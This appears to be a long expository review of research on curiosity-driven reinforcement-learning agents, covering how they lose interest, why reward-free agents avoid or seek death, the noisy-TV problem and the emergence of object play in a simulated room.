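An agent loses interest in a familiar thing only if both its policy and its world model (or the predictor in RND) keep learning. If the world model stopped learning, the familiar thing would keep its reward, and training would not steer the agent away from it. Even if the reward fell to nothing, the agent would behave the same way if its policy had stopped learning, because the policy chooses actions based on what is on the screen, not on the reward.

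In the 54-environment study, the policy's input was the four most recent frames. With learning switched off, such a policy gives the same four frames the same action probabilities no matter how often they have appeared. The agent may still walk out of a room because training made walking out likely, but it would be just as likely to leave a new room that looked the same.

Pathak and colleagues trained a policy on the first level of Mario, where it covered an average distance of 711, and then ran it unchanged on the next two levels. They also let copies of it continue learning on those levels from curiosity alone.

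| Level | Average distance, policy unchanged | Average distance after 1.5 million more iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 32 | 466 |
| Third | 319 | 98 |

Without further training, the policy did badly on the second level, probably because that level is dark and looks quite different from the first. Further training largely solved the problem. On the third level, however, further training made the agent worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point that was very hard to get past. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward, and its policy slowly degenerated as training continued. They call this "vaguely analogous to boredom."

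The agent's decline resembles boredom only to a limited extent. It fits the prediction that an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to prefer one action to another. But bored players who put down the controller can still play, whereas this agent seems to have lost some of its ability to get through the level. Testing it on a new level afterwards would help show whether it had forgotten how to play or had only stopped making progress on this one. The unchanged policy could not decline this way, however long it ran.

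A policy with a memory might behave differently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents to survive in a world with food, water and predators, using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They then stopped all learning and placed the agents in arenas they had never seen. The agents first explored in widening loops and later switched to returning directly to places where they had found food. This shows that an agent can change its behavior within a single episode while its network stays fixed, although these agents were trained on a reward for staying healthy, fed, watered and rested, not on curiosity.

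A recurrent agent trained on curiosity might learn in the same way to leave places it had recently seen, and would then keep doing so after training ended. This would be closer to the child with the toy. Pathak and colleagues' Mario policy was recurrent, but they reported only how far the unchanged policy got, which does not show whether it lost interest in anything along the way.

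## Why agents that get no reward for surviving avoid death

Curious agents get no reward for staying alive, yet Burda and colleagues found that theirs learned to avoid dying. They changed the training to rule out a possible explanation unrelated to curiosity.

### Removing the end of the game

The end-of-episode signal gives an agent with positive rewards a reason to stay alive, whatever the rewards are for. In Breakout, even a reward of 1 per step is enough for a high score, because the agent can only prolong the game by hitting the ball. If a curious agent received the same signal and learned to play well, an observer might attribute its skill to curiosity when it came from the signal.

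Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and counted rewards earned after a death as part of the same return. Death now lowers the agent's return only if the agent can expect less reward from the opening of the game than from the place where it died.

The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death takes an agent back to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen at the start of every game and can predict better than a half-demolished one. If this is right, the agent avoids death for the same reason it leaves a mastered room, which is that it can earn more reward elsewhere.

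### How strong the evidence is

Burda and colleagues state the finding in a single sentence and do not test the explanation. They report no death counts or direct measure of survival time in the paper or its appendix. The closest measure is average episode length, which they plot for eight Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two-player Pong.

Episode length is a poor measure of whether an agent avoids death. Nobody dies in Pong, so a long episode there means long rallies. In other games an agent can last a long time without avoiding any danger. Hafner (2021) points out in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* that in many earlier test environments the player can often survive by doing nothing.

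Even a count of deaths could mislead, because a curious agent that reaches dangerous rooms may die more often than a random agent that never gets that far, and still be much better at dodging. A fair test would put both agents in front of the same hazard and compare how often each dies.

Counting rooms doesn't solve the problem either. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) explains that when a game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one, it is harder for the agent to stay alive. The agent then spends more of its time in the early rooms and its average score falls, but the number of rooms it visits at least once hardly changes.

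### Alice and the secret room

Burda and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in the RND study. They trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge on the RND reward alone. The return stopped at "game over" in five runs and continued into the next game in five others.

The non-episodic agents, whose return continued past the end of each game, found more rooms and scored higher, although no agent received the score as a reward. The best setting used a discount factor of 0.999. Four of its five runs reached 6,700 points, and one run found 21 rooms, compared with 24 rooms in the game's first level.

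Burda and colleagues explain the advantage with an imaginary player called Alice. She suspects there is a secret room and attempts a tricky maneuver to reach it. She will probably fail and get a game over, but success would satisfy her curiosity. If her return stopped at game over, failing would mean losing everything she could still discover, and she might be too cautious to try. In reality she can start again, but she has to spend time replaying the earlier parts of the game, which no longer interest her much.

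On this account, agents with less reason to protect their lives should explore more, which is slightly surprising. The room counts fit this prediction, but Burda and colleagues measured rooms and scores, not deaths, so the comparison does not show whether the episodic agents were more cautious. They also give no data from human players, who may have other reasons to dislike losing.

Five runs are also few for this game. In a footnote about other experiments, Burda and colleagues warn that results in Montezuma's Revenge contain many outliers because they depend heavily on single choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right out of the first room. The run with 21 rooms is therefore less informative than the general advantage of the non-episodic agents. That advantage was smaller but still present when agents also received the game score, and the average scores were similar. The researchers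 suggest that the score helped those agents keep useful behavior.

The researchers did not let the score carry over from one game to the next, because otherwise an agent could find some points near the start, get a game over on purpose, and collect the same points again forever. Curiosity normally discourages this because, unlike points, its reward fades as a place becomes familiar. A curious agent could still repeat the same loop if the start of the game somehow stayed interesting.

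### When danger is rewarding

The RND reward is high for unfamiliar pictures, and dying can produce one. Burda and colleagues plotted the reward over an episode in which an agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The reward spiked at four moments when the agent lost a life and at eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. (One of the four also involved picking up an object, so the lost life may not have caused that spike.)

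Losing a life can therefore bring the agent a small bonus. This will rarely make a game over worthwhile, because the bonus is brief and the way back to new territory can be long. But the agent has several lives, and losing one does not end the episode. If the character reappears close by, the agent loses little progress, and a risky move may be worthwhile even when it fails. The bonus should also shrink as a particular kind of death becomes familiar. Such an agent might be drawn to new ways of dying and gradually stop repeating the old ones, though the RND study does not test this.

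Burda and colleagues found a lasting attraction to danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents kept jumping over a moving skull, which they described as "dancing with skulls," and kept passing between laser gates. Agents in another game, Pitfall!, behaved similarly.

These agents also received the game score, but they settled into dancing only once they estimated that they could reliably get few more points. The score then gave them little reason to approach the skull or to stay alive, so curiosity is a plausible cause of the dancing. Still, the score had shaped the skills they used, and an agent trained without it might not dance in the same way.

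The dancing suggests that curious agents don't always avoid danger. Their reason for avoiding the consequences of death doesn't give them a reason to stay away from things that could kill them.

### Survival under the opposite reward

Agents can also learn to survive when the reward is for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

r = log p(s)

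where p(s) is the probability that a model gives to the current state s, based on what the agent has seen so far in the episode. The logarithm is higher for likely states. A state with probability 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 gives −4.6. The agent therefore earns more by keeping its surroundings as they have been.

In a small version of Tetris, this agent learned to clear rows and keep the board low. By the end of training it no longer died, and it did about as well as an agent trained on the task's own reward. In two scenarios based on Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot that started out sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge.

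Berseth and colleagues tested two curiosity rewards, RND and the prediction error used by Pathak and colleagues, in the same worlds. In Tetris, the curious agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse as training went on. They also got worse at avoiding damage in Doom. The curious humanoids jumped off the cliff, apparently because falling put them in more varied positions.

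Curiosity does not always keep an agent alive. In Tetris the pieces arrive at random, and a new game soon produces boards that the agent has not seen. A curious agent may therefore have little reason to avoid losing, and a crowded board offers more patterns than an almost empty one. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable because they keep changing even if the agent does nothing useful. They contrast these environments with most Atari games, where an agent has to act with some skill to see anything new.

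The two kinds of agents differ in more than the direction of the reward, because the curiosity rewards depend on everything the agent has experienced during training, while the surprise-minimizing reward depends on the current episode. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison by using the same model and learning algorithm for both agents and reversing only the sign of the reward. In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent consistently survived to the 200-step limit. They do not list the surprise-maximizing agent among those that solved the game. In a maze where nothing moved, however, the surprise-maximizing agent found the goal, while the surprise-minimizing agent stood still.

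### An agent that learned to die

According to the appendix to the *SMiRL* paper, the surprise-minimizing agents at first ended their episodes early. In Doom they died as soon as they could, because dying returned them to a similar opening scene. In Tetris they quickly piled the pieces into a single tower, which ended the game with most of the board still empty.

Berseth and colleagues had to change the rules to prevent this. They made the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they let the episode continue after a loss, clearing the board but keeping the agent's record of past states. The agent then had to learn to clear rows to keep its surroundings predictable, so its perfect survival is partly a result of this rule change. The humanoid results depend less on such changes. The robots on the cliff also learned to fall less often when a fall did not end the episode.

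After dying, an agent returns to a familiar starting point, where little surprises it. This makes death unattractive to an agent that seeks surprise and attractive to one that avoids it.

Other reward-free designs discourage death by making it final. The agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) maximizes the variety of its future actions and states. It avoids death because a dead agent can only remain dead, which leaves no variety. This works only if death is final, a condition that Burda and colleagues removed for their agents.

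The designer may also have to choose how large a penalty to give death. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) tests an agent that must maintain its energy and acts to reach outcomes it has been set to prefer. With no penalty for death, the agent, under some settings, ranked being nearly starved above having full energy and behaved randomly and self-destructively. With a penalty of 100, it survived and explored.

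*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that an idealized agent's drive to preserve itself depends on the range of its rewards. The paper treats death as a state with zero reward forever, so an agent whose rewards in life are all negative does better by dying.

### Novelty, stability or fear

An observer who sees only that an agent stays alive can't tell which of these motives explains its behavior, or rule out something like fear. Fear, in the ordinary sense, is a response to the threat itself, so a frightened agent should avoid death whatever follows. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities only by changing what the agent leaves behind when it dies and what it returns to. The table applies to agents whose return includes rewards after death and who have learned what happens next.

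| What death does | Agent that seeks novelty | Agent that seeks stability | Agent that avoids death itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the agent from a new area to a familiar start | Avoids death | Seeks death | Avoids death |
| Takes it from a familiar area to a start that is new every time | Seeks death | Avoids death | Avoids death |
| Takes it from one fully mastered area to another | Is indifferent | Is indifferent | Avoids death |

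Most of the games in the study of 54 environments belong in the first row, where an agent would behave the same way whether it was seeking novelty or averse to death. Games in the second and third rows would distinguish the two motives.

Even an agent that avoided death in all three rows would not necessarily be afraid, because restoring the end-of-episode signal and giving the agent 1 point per step would produce the same pattern. A case for fear would need further evidence, such as a general change in behavior when a threat appears, before any harm is done. The dancing agents are some evidence against fear, since a frightened agent would probably keep its distance from the skull.

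### The tests that would decide

No published experiment seems to have tested reward-free agents under the conditions in either of the last two rows and counted their deaths, though a few studies come close.

The nearest case to the mastered area is an agent nicknamed Crafty, which plays the survival game Crafter. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that Crafty's expected return drops after each achievement until it stays close to zero. In many cases the agent then walks into lava and dies. The scoring rules are enough to explain this, although the paper compares it to depression. Once there is nothing left to achieve, staying alive exposes the agent to small penalties for lost health. Regaining the health earns the same amount back, but later, so it counts for less. Walking into lava kills the agent immediately, with no penalty.

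Crafty used the game's reward for training, so it is not a test of curiosity. A reward-free agent is not penalized for losing health and should die more often as its surroundings become familiar, through carelessness rather than by seeking death. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent had not forgotten how to survive, perhaps by opening a new area beyond the one it had mastered. If its skills were intact, it should start avoiding death again once it found something new there that dying would stop it from exploring.

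Crafter also comes close to the test with an unpredictable start, because it generates a new world for every episode. Hafner trained an RND agent there without game reward. Its average return, which mostly depends on the number of achievements per episode, was 0.7, compared with 2.1 for random play, though the results varied enough for the two to overlap. Dying early to see a new world would lower the return, but so would playing badly. A new world may also not be very novel, since it has the same grass, trees and water as the last one. The Craftax-Classic agents trained by Mohamed and colleagues would suit a similar test, but the results would be just as hard to interpret.

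Another approach is to change the agent's memory instead of the game. In *Never Give Up* (2020), part of the novelty reward depends on a memory that starts empty in every episode, so this part can be as high for a state the agent has visited thousands of times as for a new one. A second part slowly discourages states that are familiar from earlier episodes. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) points out that if an agent's visit counts return to zero whenever an episode ends, the opening states will always earn more reward, so its method resets the counts at random times.

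An experiment could test whether curious agents avoid death because it leads somewhere familiar. Three groups of agents would play the same game, with rewards after death still counting toward the return. The first group would keep its novelty memory throughout, the second would lose it at every game over, and the third would lose it equally often but at random times. Dying would make the start of the game new again only for the second group. If the explanation is right, that group should die more often than the other two. The third group is needed because forgetting might itself make agents play worse and so die more often.

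## What agents do in front of a noisy screen

The opening of a game loses its reward as the agent learns to predict it. Random static never becomes predictable, so an agent that seeks prediction error should have no reason to leave it. This noisy-TV problem began as a thought experiment. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version. An agent searching a maze for something valuable finds a television with a remote control. The television has only a few channels, each with its own show, and every press of the remote switches to a random one. The agent soon knows all the shows but still can't predict which will come next. Savinov and Lillicrap expect an agent that seeks surprise to stay in front of the television forever, and compare this to procrastination.

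Burda and colleagues point out that when the reward is surprisal, even an agent with a perfect world model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, which is its average surprisal. With eight equally likely channels, the best possible model gives each a probability of 1/8, so every press gives a reward of −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits, however often the agent has pressed before. The reward is 1 bit for a coin toss and zero for a fully predictable corridor.

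### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in the games among their 54 environments, so they built a maze to demonstrate it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. In a second version of the maze, they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. They tested prediction error using inverse-dynamics features and random features.

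These agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in addition to their curiosity reward. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal, but those trained on both rewards usually learned to reach it every time. The television drastically slowed this learning in both feature spaces, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

The published graph shows how often the agents reached the goal, but not how long they spent at the television. Watching it would be expected to slow their learning, so the slow learning is only indirect evidence that they did. The reward for reaching the goal also gave them a reason to leave, which an agent trained only on curiosity would not have. Their eventual successes therefore don't show that curiosity alone can lead an agent to lose interest in the television.

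In their RND study, Burda and colleagues found the problem in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained on the game score and on errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Because the game sometimes repeated the last action, an agent close to the boundary couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across. Similar behavior appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

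### Errors that practice does not remove

Burda and colleagues list several sources of prediction error. One is a lack of experience, as when an agent enters a new room. A curiosity reward is supposed to detect this kind of error, which shrinks as the agent learns, but error from the other sources can last indefinitely.

- **True randomness.** Nothing the agent could know would tell it which channel comes next.
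- **Missing information.** The outcome follows a rule, but the agent can't see what it depends on. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, give the example of something that stays out of view until the moment the agent has to predict it.
- **A model too weak for the task.** The observation contains the answer, but the network is too simple to work it out.
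- **Poor optimization.** The network could represent the right answer, but training fails to find it.

Savinov and Lillicrap may have found a case of the third kind. In their 3D tasks, every agent carried a laser-like gadget, even in tasks where it was not useful. An agent rewarded for prediction error as well as for the task kept firing the gadget at the walls instead of exploring the maze. The result of each shot was predictable in principle, but predicting it apparently required more knowledge of physics than the agent could acquire.

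Prediction error can make an agent linger whether it comes from randomness, hidden information, a network that is too small, or inadequate training. Someone watching could not tell which was the cause, but an experimenter could test for the last three by showing the agent the hidden information, giving it a larger network, or training the same network differently. If the error remained after all three changes, randomness would be the likely cause. The cause matters when describing the behavior as "interest" because a prediction-error reward does not distinguish between a hard puzzle and static, although lingering over the puzzle seems more sensible.

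### With curiosity as the only reward

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested reward-free agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next view of the game with a random photograph while the game continued. Agents with inverse-dynamics features and agents with the RND reward both got much lower game scores when this action was available. In Mario, the score is the distance covered. Scores can also fall for other reasons. When the researchers trained inverse-dynamics agents in Mario for longer, performance eventually declined in all three runs, presumably because the explored parts of the game no longer gave much reward.

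Bank Heist also turned out to contain an unintended trap. In this game, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves a maze and enters another, the banks move to random places. Reward-free agents with inverse-dynamics features learned to go in and out continually while dropping dynamite, whose explosions they couldn't predict either. This happened to earn many points, because a bank would sometimes reappear on top of the car. Anyone judging by the score would have taken this for skilled play, although the car covered much less of the maze as the score rose.

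Kim and colleagues measured attention directly. Their agents had no reward except curiosity. Each agent stood in the middle of a simulated room and could only turn to look around. Each quarter of the room contained one kind of moving sphere, and the agent could see only one quarter at a time. In a test of resistance to noise, the spheres in three of the quarters moved at random. Those in the fourth behaved more like living things, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. There were eight versions of this lifelike behavior.

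The researchers divided the time each agent had the lifelike spheres in view by the time it had the random ones in view. They called an agent fixated on noise if this ratio was more than two standard deviations below that of an agent turning at random. In a more varied room, they called an agent indifferent if its ratio was within two standard deviations of the randomly turning agent's. The last column below gives the accuracy of the final world model in the noisy room, where 1 is the accuracy reached by turning at random.

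| Reward | Fixated on noise | Indifferent | Accuracy of world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement between models | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.76 |
| RND | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Learning progress since the last update | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.46 |
| Learning progress over a longer period | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13.79 |

This is better evidence of fixation than a low score, because it records what the agents looked at. It also shows that fixation can prevent the learning that curiosity is meant to encourage, since the first three kinds of agent learned less about the room than one that turned at random. The agents received the positions of the spheres instead of images, so trouble processing images does not explain the result.

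### Why a remote control makes the problem worse

Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns by guessing the agent's actions, so they should leave out noise that the agent doesn't cause, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They can still capture noise from a television that the agent controls with a remote. If the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, a change reveals the press. The network encodes the views before and after the press separately, so it can recognize a change of channel only if the channels have different features. Training therefore encourages it to represent the channel. The agent controls when the channel changes, but the next channel is chosen at random, so the world model can't predict its features.

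In the tests by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the network needed less information. Any photograph in place of the game meant that the agent had used the extra action, so the features could have been the same for every photograph. The agents still got stuck, perhaps because nothing in the training forces the network to discard details it doesn't need.

Researchers still use this kind of test on newer methods. *CIG* includes grid worlds where the "drop" action, which has no effect on the task, produces a new random pattern. It also includes a maze where the agent can change the colors of the walls without moving.

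### Four ways to make static less rewarding

RND's predictor works on the picture already on the screen, so RND doesn't depend on guessing the next channel. The reward fades if there are only a few channels, because the predictor learns them all, but a very large supply of pictures always includes another unfamiliar one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this is why their RND agents got stuck, and found that the agents also got stuck with screens of random pixels.

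*Beyond Surprise* (2023) counts how often agents chose to watch a noisy television, which they carried with them and could watch at any time. The RND reward was highest for watching the television, even after the researchers added a memory for surprises, but with the memory the agent chose to watch less often. These agents also had a task, so the counts don't show how agents driven only by curiosity would have behaved.

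Savinov and Lillicrap train a network to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time, and reward the agent for observations that seem far from everything in its memory. Once the agent has gone through the channels, all the shows are in memory and the television stops attracting the agent, even though the order is still random. The agent explored reasonably well in the maze where the prediction-error agent kept shooting at the walls. Like RND, however, this method depends on the pictures eventually becoming familiar.

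Ensemble disagreement uses several world models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is the variance of those predictions, 0.06. For a random outcome, the models should all eventually predict the average. Once all three predict 0.5, the reward is zero, however much the outcome varies. Kim and colleagues found that their three models did not settle on a common prediction for the random spheres, which explains why this agent remained fixated in seven of eight cases. The researchers had too little memory for a larger ensemble, so the method may not always fail this way.

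Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. Their world model predicts both the next view and how far off that prediction is likely to be. Training penalizes high estimates of noise unless the errors really are large, so the model can't dismiss everything as random. For each pixel, the reward is

r = (prediction error)² − η × (estimated variance of the noise)

averaged over the whole picture, where η sets how much the estimate counts. This agent did far better than the others in Mario and Space Invaders when the photographs were available. In Bank Heist, a version with inverse-dynamics features stopped exploiting the moving banks. It covered more of the maze and scored fewer points.

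How to describe this behavior depends on η. With η = 1, a screen whose noise the model has estimated correctly gives an average reward of zero, the same as a place the agent has mastered. In Mario and Space Invaders, the researchers used η = 2 and allowed negative rewards. If the noise has a variance of 1, such a screen gives an average reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The agent should therefore prefer even a completely familiar place, which looks more like aversion than a loss of interest.

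### Monitoring learning progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. In their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), one network is the world model and a second network estimates how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

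If an update lowers the prediction error from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. The reward depends on proportional improvement, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.06 also earns 0.29. An agent may therefore stay with something it already predicts well, as long as its error keeps falling at the same proportional rate. At a random screen, the reward averages roughly zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that a simpler reward, which compares the new world model's error on each observation with that of a saved copy of the old model, can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Under simplifying assumptions, their own reward is zero when the agent has learned nothing and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a more informative observation earns more.

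Their first test used images of handwritten digits, with no agent acting. A zero was always followed by the same image, and a one by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and temporarily gave higher rewards for the random digits. A memory-based method called EDT, which rewards observations far in time from those in memory, continued to favor the random digits.

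In the second test, agents whose only reward was curiosity explored a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states. In one version nothing was random, in another a wall showed random pixels, and in a third the idle action brought up a random photograph. Over ten runs, the LPM agent visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent. EDT did best in the quiet maze with 1,276 states, slightly more than the roughly 1,269 that the published averages imply for LPM. Across all three versions, LPM averaged 7.6% more than the next best method, an advantage that comes from the noisy mazes. The results don't include how long the agents spent looking at the noise.

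The third test shows a larger difference. In a version of MountainCar, a simple driving task, agents could choose an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The task was not quite reward-free, because it had three rewards at random locations. The table shows the percentage of possible positions and speeds that the agents covered, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
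|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME, a bonus based on differences between states | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The agent with inverse-dynamics features went from one of the best explorers without noise to the worst with it, as expected when the noise depends on the agent's actions. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than four of the other methods. With noise, its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The method that estimates noise had done well in its inventors' tests but did poorly here even without noise.

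Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari games, with and without random photographs, and LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. Its intrinsic reward declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new area. The agents in these games also trained on the score, so these results add little to the evidence about agents trained only on curiosity.

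### What the fixation identifies

Some of these experiments change the reward and keep the rest of the agent the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues changed only what the network had to predict. The agent that went back and forth between two rooms finished with an average of 400 points, and the RND agent with 8,152. Kim and colleagues likewise put agents with different rewards in the same room, and fixation fell from eight of eight cases to none.

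If changing the reward formula ends the fixation, staring at noise is evidence of which reward the agent trained on, not of how curious agents behave in general. An observer who didn't know the formula could narrow it down by timing how long the agent stays at a noisy screen, since the formulas predict different lengths of stay, as in the earlier example of the corridor, the blocks and the screen. Attraction to randomness alone doesn't distinguish these agents from people, who can also be drawn to a random region.

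The staring agent attends to one thing for a long time and ignores others, which fits the behavioral meaning of interest. But interest is also supposed to promote learning, and in Kim and colleagues' room it hindered learning.

### Can static be boring?

One could object that an agent that never tires of static lacks one kind of boredom. People can be bored by what they already know, but also by what they can't make sense of, such as a lecture in a language they don't understand. Infants look away from sequences that are too simple or too complex. A prediction-error agent, however, leaves only what it has learned to predict.

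The objection is right about that reward, but agents that seek learning progress do leave static. The more successful of Kim and colleagues' two learning-progress agents turned early on from what it couldn't learn to the lifelike spheres. It then spent less time on the spheres as its predictions became accurate, which Kim and colleagues describe as "losing interest."

The other learning-progress agent shows why the first of these is not enough on its own, because an agent that ignores static may be indifferent to everything rather than bored by the static. This agent avoided fixation on noise in all eight cases, but in seven it showed no particular preference for anything else. It compared its world model with the version from one update earlier, and the two were usually so similar that it received hardly any signal. The more successful agent used a slowly changing average of its past models,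 which reached back roughly 2,000 updates.

Boredom also takes time to develop. Kim and colleagues imagine an infant on a playground bench who enjoys watching rustling leaves for a while, then turns to a parent's face. LPM is meant to give static almost no reward from the start, so an agent that follows it closely would hardly look at the leaves. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method gave random digits a higher reward until it had learned how unpredictable they were. An agent with that reward would behave more like the infant, watching the leaves for a while before turning away.

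## How curious agents come to play with objects

The agents in Kim and colleagues' room could watch the moving spheres but not touch them. An agent that can push things can create its own unpredictable events. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built a simulated playroom to see whether such an agent would start playing with objects with no outside reward for doing so.

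### The simulated playroom

The room is 10 meters square and holds the agent and one or two objects from a set of 16 shapes, such as cones, cylinders and pyramids. The agent's body is a sphere with a forward-facing camera. It can move forward and backward, turn, and push or twist any object that is in view and within 2 meters. The agent has no arms, so the force acts from a distance. With one object in the room, an action is eight numbers: two for the agent's own movement, three for the push and three for the twist. With two objects, an action is 14 numbers. Every 8,000 to 33,000 steps the room resets, and the agent and objects start again in random places.

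The main agent's world model predicts an action from the views before and after it and the actions on either side of it. It predicts whether each of the action's numbers is clearly negative, close to zero or clearly positive. The agent seeks out situations in which these predictions are wrong. Pathak and colleagues used such predictions only to learn good features, and rewarded errors in predicting the next features. Haber and colleagues also trained a second agent, closer to Pathak and colleagues' design, whose world model predicts the features of the next view.

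A separate network, the self-model, learns to predict the world model's errors. It takes the two latest views and a proposed action a. For each of the next T steps, it estimates the probability that the world model's error will exceed a fixed threshold. The sum of these probabilities, σ(a), is the number of large errors the agent can expect over those steps if it begins with that action. The agent draws 1,000 random actions, computes σ for each, and picks one with a probability proportional to

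exp(β · σ(a))

where the fixed number β sets how strongly the agent favors large errors. If β is 1, an action with σ = 3 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as an action with σ = 1. The "self-aware" in the paper's title refers to this network, which represents nothing about the agent except how wrong its world model is likely to be.

### From moving around to moving things

At first, the agents behaved like random ones, mostly moving around and rarely coming near an object. The world model's error fell as it learned the effects of the agent's own movement, then rose again because the agent had started to seek out the object. The main agent eventually had the object in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random.

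Haber and colleagues use the term "play states" for these frames, in which the agent could push the object, whether or not it did. Nearly every action the agent draws includes some force, so it was probably pushing the object most of that time. It also learned to find the object. In one example, the self-model predicted larger errors for turning around to look for an object, for approaching a distant one, and for turning to keep a nearby one in view.

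With two objects in the room, the main agent reached a further stage in which it gathered both, and its average distance from them fell to about 2 meters, the limit of its reach. This happened only when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead (T = 40). With T = 5, the agent stayed with one object at a time, as it did with T = 20 in a companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018). The second agent never reached this stage, even with a long horizon. A likely reason the horizon matters is that gathering two objects takes many steps, and the extra errors come only once both are close, too late for an agent that predicts only five steps ahead.

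According to Haber and colleagues, the agent learns how its own movement works, gets "bored" and turns to objects. The companion paper calls predicting the agent's own movement boring without quotation marks, but they are justified, because the agent may never have been interested in its own movement. It acted like a random agent during the first stage, and Haber and colleagues explain that the self-model first had to learn which actions lead to large errors. The agent may have turned to objects when it learned where the errors were, rather than when it got bored with its own movement.

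The design also encouraged this shift. Haber and colleagues write that they tuned the threshold for large errors "for object attention." Early in training, it had to lie above nearly all errors about the agent's own movement and below nearly all errors about objects. With one object, the self-model had only this threshold, so it learned to predict something close to whether the agent would be handling the object. Nobody told the agent what an object was, but this tuning made its attention to objects less spontaneous than it looks.

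The playroom offers little evidence that an agent tires of objects. In a room half as wide, with the agent's top speed also halved, the same stages appeared about four times as fast, and after a while the world model's error dipped. The researchers expected the same dip in the larger room but lacked the computing power to run the agent long enough. The dip means that the objects had become more predictable, not that the agent had stopped pushing them.

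### Removing one part at a time

Haber and colleagues disabled parts of the main agent separately (ablation) to test what each contributed. In some versions, the world model's visual encoder, which turns pictures into features, had random connections that stayed fixed. In others, the agent acted at random instead of choosing high-error actions. The table shows results for training with one object. The last two columns show how well each agent guessed the force on an object and how well a simple classifier could use what the agent's networks had learned to tell the 16 shapes apart.

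| Agent | Frames with object in reach (%) | Guesses of force correct (%) | Shapes recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 61.1 | 51.1 | 28.5 |
| Second agent, predicts next features | 12.8 | 45.1 | 18.7 |
| Main agent with frozen encoder | 47.9 | 33.1 | 22.0 |
| Main agent with random actions | 0.40 | 42.1 | 12.3 |
| Frozen encoder and random actions | 0.50 | 20.8 | 13.0 |

The choice of actions makes the largest difference. An agent with the same world model that acted at random almost never had the object within reach, and it learned less about objects. Handling objects also made the main agent's networks more than twice as good for recognizing shapes, a task the agent had never trained on. Training with two objects raised its result on this task further, to 39.7%.

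The world model of the agent with the frozen encoder had trouble learning even how the agent itself moved. In test scenes with no object in reach, the model identified the agent's forward speed correctly 56% of the time, compared with 95% for the main agent's model. (If the speeds were evenly spread, always giving one of the two most common answers would be right about 45% of the time.) The agent still had the object within reach in 47.9% of frames. So an agent can turn to objects before it has mastered its own movement, as long as the objects produce more error. This counts against the idea that it turns to them out of boredom.

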